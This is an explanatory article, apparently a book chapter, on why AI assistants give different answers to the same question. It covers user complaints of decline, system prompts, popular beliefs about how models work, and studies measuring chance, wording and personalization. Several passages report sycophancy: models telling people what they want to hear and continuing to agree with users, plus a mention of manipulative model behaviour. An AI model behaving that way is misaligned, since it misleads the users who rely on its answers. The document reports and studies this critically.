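After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the share of posts with this theme rose by 9.3 percentage points. OpenAI had openly replaced GPT-4o, which many people had built into their work and private lives. One user said that GPT-4o had been a sharp critic of fiction, while GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it hadn't.

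The theme rose by 6.8 points after Claude 4.1, partly because of a bug at the end of August 2025, which Anthropic acknowledged and then marked as fixed. Some users insisted that the decline had continued. Others had expected a decline from the start, and one of them advised people to save screenshots on release as proof for when "they quietly make it worse in a few weeks". People who are already collecting evidence of a decline are likely to find some, whether or not the model changes.

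After the release of Gemini 2.5, it rose by 5.6 points, but Rahimzadeh and colleagues say they cannot safely attribute this rise to a single cause. They compared the 104 days before the release with the 104 days after it, and in the later period Google switched to a new version of the model, launched other products and changed what people could use for free. Some users blamed the new version, and others asked whether the model had got worse after Google's conference.

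These increases are approximate. The labelling software divided the posts into batches of about 1,000 and checked each post only for the themes it had found in that batch. It could miss a complaint about falling quality if it hadn't identified that theme in the batch.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, followed one community over a similar period, using 137,154 posts by 89,346 people. About 3% of all posts mentioned a recent drop in quality, and users kept making this complaint as ChatGPT changed greatly over those years. The share was 3.9% in November 2023 and 5.0% in November 2025, but the long-term trend was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of topics tested.

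People mean different things by "worse" depending on what they use an assistant for. Users mentioned a drop in quality in 6.6% of posts about feeling attached to ChatGPT or keeping company with it, compared with 1.0% of posts about using it for therapy. In the week after GPT-5 came out, users complained in 1,332 posts about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30.5% of these posts involved emotional engagement. For these users, a model that scored higher on coding and mathematics tests could still be a downgrade because it no longer felt like the one they knew.

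### Declines with no confirmed cause

The Claude Code case is unusual because the company found specific faults and published them. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found no "conclusive large issue" behind a consistent decline. The team blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features.

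Investigators can also miss things. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, describes a fault that began with a security feature in a release on October 1, 2025. By this account, johnzfitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, more than two months after OpenAI's investigation, and a fix followed the next day. Even if the account is correct, it doesn't show that this fault caused most of the complaints.

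People who post that an assistant has gotten worse often describe different problems. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, some users say that the tool hangs or seems to be down, and another says it has become almost useless for even the smallest tasks. One user is glad not to be "the only one". A server that stops responding and a model that writes bad code have different causes, even though the replies look like agreement.

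In another thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a user said the model no longer worked for hours at its highest reasoning setting and seemed less capable. Another user had gone back to GPT-5.4. The shorter runs could mean that OpenAI had reduced the model's effort, but a more efficient model would also finish sooner.

Axios mentions habituation as another possible explanation. People get used to abilities that once amazed them and start to notice the flaws. They may also give the assistant harder work as they come to rely on it, so it fails more often even though it hasn't changed.

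Chance alone would produce some convincing complaints. Suppose an assistant's failure rate stays at 10%. Someone who gives it 20 tasks a week should expect two failures, but has about a 4% chance of getting five or more. Among 100,000 such users, around 4,300 would have a week that bad, and they are the ones most likely to ask online whether anyone else has noticed a change. Chance also makes complaints hard for companies to interpret. Anthropic says the first reports about Claude Code in March were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

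### The belief that the company tells the assistant what to say

In the broad sense, this belief is true of most assistants, because system prompts exist to control how they answer. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 system prompts, mostly for single-purpose chatbots. The instructions covered seven topics, including the assistant's role and tone, safety rules, and values such as objectivity.

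They also surveyed 109 people. When asked about system prompts, 43.1% said they had known of them, 45% had suspected something similar, and 11.9% had been unaware. These figures probably overstate what the public knows, because most participants used AI at least several times a week, and it's easy to say you suspected something after hearing about it.

Most participants (83.5%) saw risks in system prompts. They divided 100 points among ten possible risks, and biased worldviews got the most, 16.4 on average. One participant thought companies might "manipulate the AI to give answers that would benefit the companies". Another objected that the values of technologists in "a few urban centers" don't reflect those of the people who use their products. A participant who saw no risks argued that system prompts, if done correctly, are there to reduce risks.

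The survey asked about risks in general, so it can't show how often people blame the system prompt for a particular answer. One participant did describe doing so when an assistant refused an innocent request: "I get curious about the system prompt limiting the AI."

A company can quickly change how it steers its assistant. In July 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced hate speech and adopted racist personas. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, and Neumann and colleagues reproduce several edits from a single week. On July 9 xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. On July 12 it added a similar one. On July 15 it removed a line that allowed vulgarity and added one telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

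A user who thought that Grok's politics had changed that week could therefore have found edits to support the idea. Users of other assistants often can't check, because most companies keep their system prompts secret and some instruct the model not to reveal them. Even a published prompt shows only what the company asked for, not how much the answers changed as a result. Companies rarely report tests of this, though Anthropic's 3% figure for its word limits is an exception.

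Refusals can also change when the instructions change. Within a few months, Anthropic's published prompts for Claude went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic sexual or violent content. A novelist who found that Claude began refusing to write a bloody scene would have had good reason to attribute the change to the company.

Reddit users' expectations of an assistant affected what they saw as censorship. Musk had promoted Grok 3 as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues found users who took its refusals and evasive answers as a broken promise. One asked whether Grok had become "heavily censored" that day. In Dai and colleagues' study of r/ChatGPT, censorship and content rules came up in 5.4% of posts in November 2025 and perceived bias in only 0.5%. A refusal is easier to notice than a slanted answer, which readers may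 miss unless they already disagree with it.

The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 shows that steering can come from outside the system prompt. After its release in January 2025, some users complained that it refused to answer questions on politically sensitive topics or deleted its answers. The software around the model probably made the deletions, because a language model can't remove text already on the screen. Refusals are harder to trace, but anyone with the right equipment can download R1 and run it without DeepSeek's website or system prompt. If it still refuses, the likely cause is its training. Training can also make two rival assistants disagree when neither has instructions on the subject.

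A political slant can also come from the user's own opinions rather than from the company, as the experiments on stored political views and on sycophancy showed. Two people with opposing views could each get an answer that leans their way, compare answers, and conclude that the company is biased against one of them.

Most participants in the survey by Neumann and colleagues wanted to check system prompts for themselves. About 89% wanted at least some access, even though 72.5% accepted that publishing the prompts could create security risks. Asked when they wanted to see the information, 54.6% chose whenever the system was updated. Only 8.3% wanted to edit the prompts without restriction, and one participant explained, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI".

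## Beliefs that the assistant looks answers up, answers at random or has a mind

Memory, wording and company changes could all differ between two answers, but people's beliefs about how the assistant produces answers also limit which explanations make sense to them. For example, the two colleagues who asked ChatGPT whether a program could request more reasoning got a no and a yes. Someone who thinks ChatGPT looks answers up in a database has to suppose that the questions or the users differed, or that somebody updated the database in between. Someone who thinks it answers at random needs no explanation beyond chance. Someone who thinks it has a mind can say that it couldn't be bothered the first time, or that it changed its opinion.

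The link between these beliefs and differing answers is mostly inferred, because researchers have usually asked people to explain wrong or strange answers, not two answers that differ. There is a little direct evidence, though. Some of Seymour and colleagues' participants expected Copilot's answer to change only if its sources did, which is how a lookup would behave. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students, one of whom wrote that if the answer changes every time, "it usually means the model is guessing rather than recalling accurate knowledge". This student believed the model could either look answers up or guess, and used repetition to tell which it was doing.

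### How many people think it looks answers up

The best figures come from a survey that the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, ran with Tavern Research in August 2025. They polled 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses their public data, gives the answers to a question about what the AI is doing when it responds to a prompt:

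| What the AI is doing | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| "Looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| "Guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

About two thirds therefore chose a description in which the answer exists before anyone asks. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing word guessing. Using an assistant doesn't seem to correct the belief, probably because a fluent answer looks the same whether the software found it or wrote it.

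The 45% may overstate how many people firmly believe that the assistant looks answers up in a database. The four shares add up to 100%, so people who had no idea apparently had to pick one of the options. None of the options mentions searching the web and summarizing the results, and anyone who had that in mind would probably have chosen the database. The word "guessing" may also have put off people who knew that the model predicts words but thought the term made it sound careless.

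Still, researchers keep finding the belief that models look answers up. In Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey, even students about to graduate in computer engineering wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". Many thought that a model makes something up when it can't find the answer there. In *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ganguly, Garika and Johri (2026) collected 64 diagrams from students on a technology ethics course and found that the students knew the names and uses of AI tools much better than how the tools work.

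*Where Information Comes From*, by the news and technology research center CNTI, describes interviews with people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least weekly and follow the news. The interviewees shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. One person in India called AI chatbots "nothing but a library", and others there thought chatbots collect data from "sources like Google and YouTube". CNTI gives no numbers because it chose its interviewees for variety.

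Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study how people form such ideas. Participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from using chatbots, and compared chatbots with familiar objects. All of these can mislead people. For example, "machine learning" could suggest that the assistant learns from each conversation, and the familiar object most like a chat box is a search engine, which does look things up.

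Hands-on teaching can weaken the belief. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) compared 162 pairs of explanations that students gave for odd or incorrect text, one from before and one from after they trained a language model themselves. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model searches the web, fell from 37 to 10. Afterwards, students often blamed too little training data, which may have been the actual problem with the models they had just trained.

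### What a lookup explains

"It searches the web" was a misconception about the models in that lesson, but it fairly describes part of what many assistants now do. Gizmodo describes how a chatbot with search gathers information from the web while it produces an answer. If the search results have changed since last week, "the data changed" may be the right explanation for a new answer.

Some of CNTI's interviewees used this idea well. One asked about college football games and got last year's schedule. Another noticed that every article an assistant linked to dated from early 2024, and a third got month-old articles about a fast-moving story. They responded with more specific prompts, which is sensible when a search has returned old pages. They could do this only because they already knew enough about the subject to notice that the results were out of date.

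The belief that an assistant looks answers up leaves out a step, because the assistant still has to write the answer after it finds a source. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the AI summary in Google's search results cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The article existed and the software found it, so the lookup had worked. Two friends' assistants could likewise read identical pages and write different answers. Someone who pictures a database would conclude that one friend had got an outdated record.

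Most of CNTI's interviewees assumed that an assistant's text would match any source it linked to, and few checked every time. One American said there was no need, since "you can always double check if you want to". Another wondered how much of an answer came from each source and wanted Fox News and CNN to count equally. A model doesn't normally calculate such shares, so an assistant that gave percentages would probably be making them up.

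When the interviewees did check an answer, the most common method seemed to be asking a second chatbot. Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between two libraries with independent collections, because language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistake. If the chatbots disagree, one may have worse information, or both may give answers that vary from one chat to the next. Asking each again in a new chat would help distinguish these cases.

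An assistant pictured as a library also seems neutral. Many of the Indian interviewees used chatbots to get away from biased news media, and an American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion". This picture leaves out the companies' instructions and later training, so it is hard for users who hold it to explain why two assistants would lean in different directions on the same question, except by saying that they drew on different sources.

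Thinking of the assistant as a database also implies that a big enough one would always give the right answer. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite work by Kalai and colleagues (2025) showing that models can get facts wrong even when the training data covers them well. The fault can lie in how the model produces the answer, which more data alone won't fix.

### What chance explains

It's harder to say how many people think that assistants answer at random. The 28% in the Searchlight survey chose "guessing what words should come next", and prediction was the most common idea among the engineering students who blamed false answers on the way models generate text. Those students answered under their own names on a course website and could look things up first, which at least one did. But people who believe that a model predicts words don't necessarily believe that it answers at random. They could think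 that it always chooses the likeliest word, in which case the same prompt should always get the same answer.

Shoufan and Esmaeil's own advice could give students the impression that the same prompt always gets the same answer. They recommend teaching that a model works by "selecting the most probable next word". This corrects the belief that a model looks answers up in a database, but it describes a model at a temperature of zero. A student taught this way would still be puzzled when two friends got different answers to the same prompt, and might look for the cause in some difference between the friends.

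*LLMs Unplugged* (Swift, 2026) describes teaching activities in which participants build a small language model by hand. They record in a table which words follow which in a text, then generate new text by weighted random choice. If "the" comes before "cat" three times and before "dog" once, "cat" should have a three in four chance of coming next. Two people using the same table will soon have different sentences, and they can see that the random choices caused the difference, not the table or the people. More than 400 people have taken part, and participants said the activities made language models less mysterious.

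Chance explains many differences between answers, which the database picture leaves out. But calling the answers random can suggest that they are all equally likely, when some may be much more likely than others. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 90% of the time. Someone who asks three times has a 27% chance of seeing both answers, and might conclude that the model has no information about the subject. If the model instead gives a popular myth 99% of the time, all three answers will repeat the myth about 97% of the time.

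The student who repeated questions to catch the model guessing had a reasonable but limited test. Changing answers are a sign that the model is unsure, and Shoufan and Esmaeil mention automated detectors built on "semantic entropy", which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. But answers that stay the same may still be wrong, and varied answers to a request for five films to watch tonight aren't a sign of guessing, because far more than five films would be good answers.

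The belief that answers are random is also hard to disprove, since chance could have produced almost any pair of answers. It can stop people from looking for a real cause. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiment, for example, the earlier conversation swayed the recommended salary. A user who attributed an odd figure to chance would miss this cause, which they could remove by starting a new chat.

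### How many people think it has a mind

Surveys seem to show that many people believe assistants have minds, though the questions measure different things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a study by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) in which a majority of a representative US sample attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT. More frequent users attributed more conscious experience to it, but the study can't show whether use leads to the belief or the reverse.

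The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) reports that 40% of Americans who use language models say the one they use most acts as if it understands them at least some of the time. The figure for empathy is 22%. A person can say that a model acts as if it understands without believing that it does.

Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* comes closer to measuring what people really think. In September 2025, 37% said their main assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said it doesn't, and 16% weren't sure. Verasight presents these as figures for Americans in general, but only 353 of the survey's 1,519 participants answered. Its page *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment* covers a group of the same size from the same survey, and says they had used AI for mental health or emotional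 support. These people may well be readier than others to see intentions in an assistant. With only 353 answers, the margin of error for the 10-point gap between "yes" and "no" is about 12 points, so it's not certain that "no" was ahead.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) studied how people see AI through metaphors rather than direct questions. They collected nearly 12,000 metaphors from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, ranging from "library" to "friend". To score how humanlike each one was, they had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". The average score rose by 34% over the period, and a similar score for warmth rose by 41%. The first increase doesn't mean that 34% more people see AI as human. The metaphor "AI is a teacher" gets a humanlike score, but someone who uses it may mean only that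 AI explains things well.

The same problem affects everyday talk. Many of CNTI's interviewees said that chatbots "know", "understand" or "think". CNTI judged that some were clearly just using these words as a shortcut, but that the words added to the confusion of others, who assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) similarly warns that a person can say a chatbot is conscious, or imply it with a phrase like "it cares", without believing it. The way a model is presented also affects which mental capacities people attribute to it, as an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found.

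### What a mind explains

Describing an assistant's character can help users predict its behavior whether or not it has a mind, because training gives models lasting tendencies. The tests of sycophancy showed that "It tells people what they want to hear" is a good prediction for most assistants. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite research by Fanous and colleagues (2025) in which models that had started to go along with a user continued to do so 78.5% of the time.

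Calling an assistant "lazy" can also be accurate. Programmers who thought Claude Code had stopped making an effort in March 2026 were giving a fairly good description of a reasoning setting that Anthropic had lowered. "Lazy" was a better explanation than "the database changed" because it was about how much work went into an answer.

Mood is a less useful explanation. Mehta and colleagues' scores suggest that a rude conversation can lower the quality of later replies, so "it's in a bad mood" may be a decent guide to the rest of that conversation and a reason to start a new one. Nothing supports mood as an explanation for why Tuesday's answers were worse than Monday's.

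The belief that an assistant has a mind misleads users most when two people compare answers. The software runs the model separately for each person, and neither run has access to the other. But a person with an opinion normally gives everyone the same one, so if ChatGPT tells one friend yes and the other no, it seems to have lied to one of them or changed its mind. If one of them asks ChatGPT why it told the other something different, it can write a believable reason without having seen the other chat.

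A similar misunderstanding can arise when a user objects to an answer and the assistant apologizes and gives another, because it looks as if the assistant has thought again. Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that students can't tell a real correction from mere agreement, because both come with the same apology. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages from 36 students and found that apologies by ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of increased use. They think students find it rewarding when a conversation that has gone wrong gets repaired. The students who argued with ChatGPT, and so got more apologies, may also have been the keenest users to begin with.

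Some people explain an assistant's answers by saying that it has no mind. One engineering student wrote that models make things up "because they cant think". Even if this explains mistakes, it doesn't explain why an assistant gives two different answers, since it would have been unable to think both times.

### When the answer makes no sense

In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave meaningless replies, and then interviewed them. Participants who had studied computer science or regularly used language models saw the replies as errors, while novices saw them as something ChatGPT had done of its own accord. ChatGPT, which had seemed soothing and polite, now seemed like an obscure "alien" or a humanlike being that might be hostile to people.

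The experienced users had a better explanation. They saw a strange reply as an error, so they could try again without looking for a motive, while the novices wondered what ChatGPT wanted. But "error" can be misleading too if it means a bug. Some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students thought that false answers came from mistakes in the code, but a model that is working normally can produce them. Current assistants produce far less outright nonsense than ChatGPT 3.5 did, so today's novices may mostly see answers that are sensible but different, which give them less reason to be alarmed.

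Di Lodovico (2025), in *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, reports similar interviews about Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. Its 20 participants ascribed various "mental states" to the model while explaining its pictures. They sometimes formed a theory from the pictures and sometimes applied a theory they already had. Stable Diffusion doesn't chat, so conversation can't be the only thing that makes people think of a mind. Making pictures may be enough, because people associate it with humans.

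### Holding several pictures at once

Survey respondents had to choose one description, but in practice people often combine several. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by language models, found that users attributed human motives to a model even while recognizing that it worked by statistics. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024), children compared ChatGPT to Google, to "an advanced Alexa" and to a calculator. The study calls this a "pastiche" model, made up of several pictures that may not fit together. One girl was shocked when ChatGPT got a maths problem wrong, because she had thought there was "no chance" of that.

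A mixture of beliefs like this can be more accurate than a single one. If an assistant searches the web, picks its words partly at random and tends to agree with people, a user who had all three in mind would understand it better than a user who considered only one. But a mixture also makes any answer easy to explain afterwards. If a user can blame old data for one answer, luck for another and a bad mood for a third, no answer will count against any of these explanations, and the user has no reason to find out which was right.

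## How much each cause contributes when they are measured apart

To measure how much memory, wording, updates and chance each contribute to differing answers, a study has to change one at a time and keep the rest the same. Few studies have done this with the products people use. The most useful is a month-long experiment in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026).

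### The same questions for 30 days

From September 13 to October 12, 2026, Vasilyev gave the same two prompts to five chatbot setups through their ordinary chat pages. The setups were Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. One prompt listed 40 actions by US presidents since 2009, such as the Affordable Care Act and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and asked for a score from -5 to +5 for each action's effect on the country over 50 years. The other listed 15 hypothetical reforms and asked for a score from 1 to 5 for each. Vasilyev ran each prompt twice in a row each day, which produced 16,500 judgments.

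Every run took place in a new temporary chat, so earlier conversations couldn't influence the answers. The study therefore has nothing to say about personalization, but it can compare chance, the passing of time and the choice of assistant. These are the average gaps between two scores for the same presidential action:

| What differed | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (identical prompts on one day) | 0.27 to 0.55 |
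| The order of the items and one day | 0.08 to 0.20 more |
| A further 24 days | usually 0.06 to 0.14 more |
| The assistant (on the same day) | mostly 0.67 to 0.88 |

The scores are whole numbers, so a gap of 0.3 could mean that seven pairs in ten matched and the other three differed by one point.

The jump from one day to the next probably came from the new list order rather than the passage of time. Vasilyev shuffled the list every day and used the same order for both of that day's runs, and one more day of news can hardly change the verdict on a law from 2010. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the order and the date always changed together. If Vasilyev is right, shuffling the list affected the scores about as much as waiting another three weeks did.

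The choice of assistant mattered most. Scores from different assistants differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. That gap includes random variation in both assistants' scores, but it is still larger than the gap of 0.46 to 0.62 between scores that Gemini or one of the Claude setups gave 25 days apart. The only small gap between setups was between the two Opus settings, which differed by 0.38 points, about as much as each setting's own scores varied.

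Few of these differences were opposite verdicts. Two different assistants disagreed on whether an action was good or bad for the country in 4.3% of comparisons. Two runs of the same assistant disagreed in under 1% of comparisons for the Claude models and almost 4% for Gemini. But a few items were much less stable than these averages suggest. Scores for the reshaping of the federal judiciary ran from -5 to +5, and someone who asked about that item would think assistants are inconsistent.

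Vasilyev's prompt also defined each score, which probably made the answers more alike than a casual question would. The study used a single English wording, and three of its five setups came from Anthropic.

### Three changes behind the same name

Three of the services changed during the experiment, and the scores changed when they did. Users who believe "they changed it" may therefore be right, although the slow drift over the month makes that belief look weak.

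On September 27, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service. The only visible changes were that "incognito mode" became "Temporary chat" and, a day later, the separate Think option disappeared. Mistral's comments became three to four times longer, its confidence fell by about one point out of five, and its scores became milder and moved 40% closer to the average of the other assistants. Mistral had announced the migration in its release notes, but its documentation doesn't name the model behind the new mode.

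The change in Claude Sonnet 5 was harder to notice. Vasilyev asked it every day for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. It usually replied January 2026, but on six days in September it replied August 2026. On those days its comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less important and less disputed. Its scores for the presidential actions hardly changed in size. On September 22, which fell between those days, its stated cutoff, comments and ratings all went back to normal. Models' reports about themselves are unreliable, but a random mistake about the cutoff wouldn't explain why the other answers changed on the same days. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name.

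Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days between September 15 and 21. It scored 8% of the actions as zero at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. Its confidence fell by about half a point, but the length of its comments and its reported cutoff didn't change. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 shows no revision that month. The episode ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

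Vasilyev doesn't know what caused this. The timing would fit a user's suspicion that Anthropic had weakened the old model to make the new one look better, but it would also fit a technical side effect of preparing the release. A score of zero meant no material effect in the long run, and it isn't clear that this is a worse answer. Vasilyev looked at the data before picking out the five days, which makes chance patterns look more convincing. But 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly when Vasilyev compared all the days before the release with all the days after it.

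An average for drift is misleading. Time made very little difference on most days, but Mistral's single change helped move its scores about one point from where they had been 25 days earlier, which is more than the usual gap between two assistants.

An earlier study, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), found a similar mixture of gradual and sudden changes. The researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They used APIs because most chat sites limited the number of questions and because they couldn't easily stop past chats from affecting the answers there. GPT-4o's answers changed abruptly on October 2, when the name "GPT-4o" began to point to a newer version of the model.

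Cen and colleagues couldn't explain another sudden change, which appeared in several Claude and GPT models on September 3. Two rival companies are unlikely to have changed several models on the same day. The researchers also switched to a new version of Perplexity's model that day, so something in their own software may have changed. Likewise, if every assistant seems to get worse in the same week, something may have changed on the user's side.

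### Identical prompts, different answers

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times on each of five models at a temperature of zero. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

Variation depended heavily on the task. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of simple logic puzzles but for only half of the college maths questions. It didn't write identical text in all ten runs for any of the maths questions. The models also tended to vary more when they wrote longer answers.

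When Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own computers, without the techniques that providers use to speed up their services, it gave the same answers every time. They suspect that answers vary because providers process many customers' requests together. If so, other customers' requests can slightly affect the answer a user gets. None of the users quoted so far suggested this explanation. The models are old now, but providers still need to share expensive hardware among customers.

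Chance can also affect whether an answer is true. In *Stochastic lies* (2024), Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues tested how three chatbots handled Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. In October 2023, four people typed the same 28 questions into Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat at around the same time, on the same university network and in a new chat for each question. The researchers compared the answers with facts that three experts had agreed on. When two people used the same chatbot, the accuracy ratings of their answers differed on 3% to 53% of the questions. Bard rejected the claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas when one person asked, but treated it as a realistic possibility when another did.

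The figure of up to 53% is far higher than the 4% or less that Vasilyev found for opposite verdicts from one assistant. Three years of progress may explain part of the gap, but the studies also counted different things. Vasilyev's assistants chose a number on a defined scale. Makhortykh and colleagues had to sort free text into true, partly true and false, and an answer could move from "true" to "partly true" by leaving out one detail. They also couldn't completely rule out personalization, because four different people asked the questions.

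### Why the causes have no fixed ranking

It would be convenient to have one set of percentages, with so much for wording, so much for chance and so much for the model. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, produced two very different sets from the same answers. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. They then divided up the variance, a measure of how widely results spread around their average:

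| Source of the variation | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeating one prompt on one model | 11% | 34% |
| Prompts that suited some models better than others | 12% | 11% |

Someone who counted the ideas would conclude that wording barely matters and chance matters a lot, but judging the ideas' originality would lead to nearly the opposite conclusion.

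The percentages also depend on which prompts the researchers chose. One of the ten gave the model a creative persona, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. These two change the task, so the 36% doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone. If all ten had been close paraphrases, the share would almost certainly have been smaller.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared the effects of rewording and chance more fairly. They gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings were more likely to disagree about the right answer than repeated answers to one wording. In one test, a small Qwen model's repeated answers disagreed 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to different wordings. Chance contributes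 to both figures, so rewording itself added about 11 percentage points.

In most of the combinations, asking a question in five different wordings was more likely to produce at least one right answer than asking it five times in the same wording, but less likely to produce five right answers. Rewording is therefore a good way for a user to get past a failure, and a strict way to check whether an answer is stable.

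### When wording reveals who is asking

A user can separate the effect of saved memories from the effect of wording by turning memory off and asking the same question in the same words. No setting turns off implicit personalization, because the cues are in the wording itself.

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, use the example "What color is a football?" The spelling suggests an American, whose football is brown. "Colour" suggests someone British, who probably has a black and white ball in mind. The causal question they pose is whether the user's background has an effect on the model's response. They call the background B and the response Y, and say there is an effect if, for some pair of backgrounds,

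P(Y | do(B = American)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = British)).

Here "do" means that an experimenter sets the background, instead of observing who happens to ask. The formula compares the probabilities of all possible responses, because two responses could differ by chance even if the background had no effect.

Jin and colleagues could not set B directly inside a model, so they changed the style of a prompt, tried to keep its meaning the same, and compared the responses in pairs. The results were mixed, and the models they tested are now old.

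Switching between American and British words changed the answers of all seven models, according to a statistical test. But the average similarity between the paired answers was 0.83 to 0.85 out of 1, which is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to an identically worded question would have been.

They also asked for essays using prompts in standard American English, African American English and the English of second-language learners. They conclude that only one model, Alpaca, wrote essays of different quality depending on the style. By their own significance threshold, however, six of the seven models differed on at least one pair of styles, though not always in the same direction. Rewriting the prompts may also have changed what they asked for. In one example, "Use specific reasons to support your answer" became "Why you say that?"

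In a third test, the prompt stated a belief, for example that the earth is flat, and then asked about something else, such as whether vaccination causes autism. For six of the eight models, accuracy on the question was 7 to 9.5 percentage points lower after a false belief than after a true one, an effect of what the user said rather than how they said it.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that small cues, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang phrase "no cap", can move a model's recommendations towards stereotypes. It cites earlier research by Hofmann and colleagues, in which dialect alone led models to suggest less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical criminal cases, harsher sentences. Researchers can often detect a user's likely traits in a model's internal activity, but that doesn't prove that the traits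 affect the answer. The 2026 study provides stronger evidence that they do, because the internal change that a cue produced tracked the change in the recommendations.

Users can't look inside the model, so their best clue is the direction of the change. Ordinary rewordings shouldn't shift answers in any consistent direction. If "colour" regularly moves the answer towards soccer balls and other small changes don't, the model is probably responding to the kind of person who writes "colour". But it may only be using the spelling to interpret "football" in that sentence. In a case like this, "it knows me" and "you asked it differently" describe the same cause, and no experiment on the answers alone could show that one of them is wrong.

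### A test that readers can run

Most cases are easier than the football, and a user can learn a good deal from their own account. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) mentions individual users as possible auditors of the chatbots they use every day. It also warns that tests on a copy of a chatbot, which are faster and usually cheaper, may not match the real thing. So the test below uses the real product:

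1. Choose a question with a short answer, such as "Should I lease or buy my next car? Answer in one word." Decide beforehand what will count as a different answer.
2. Switch off memory and custom instructions. Ask the question ten times in exactly the same words, with a new chat each time.
3. With both still off, ask it in ten other ways that keep the meaning and reveal nothing new about you.
4. Switch memory on and ask the original question ten more times, again in new chats.
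5. A week later, repeat step 2.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* had no baseline for the participants' accounts in its field audit. Step 2 provides one, and only differences beyond it count as evidence for another cause.

If the assistant draws on past chats, the first answers in step 4 can influence the later ones, so it's best to delete each test chat and check that it left no saved memory. Alternating between steps 2 and 4 also helps, in case the company changes something halfway through. If the assistant searches the web, the reader should compare its sources as well as its conclusions. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), AI agents tended to cite sources that suited the user's preferences or political party.

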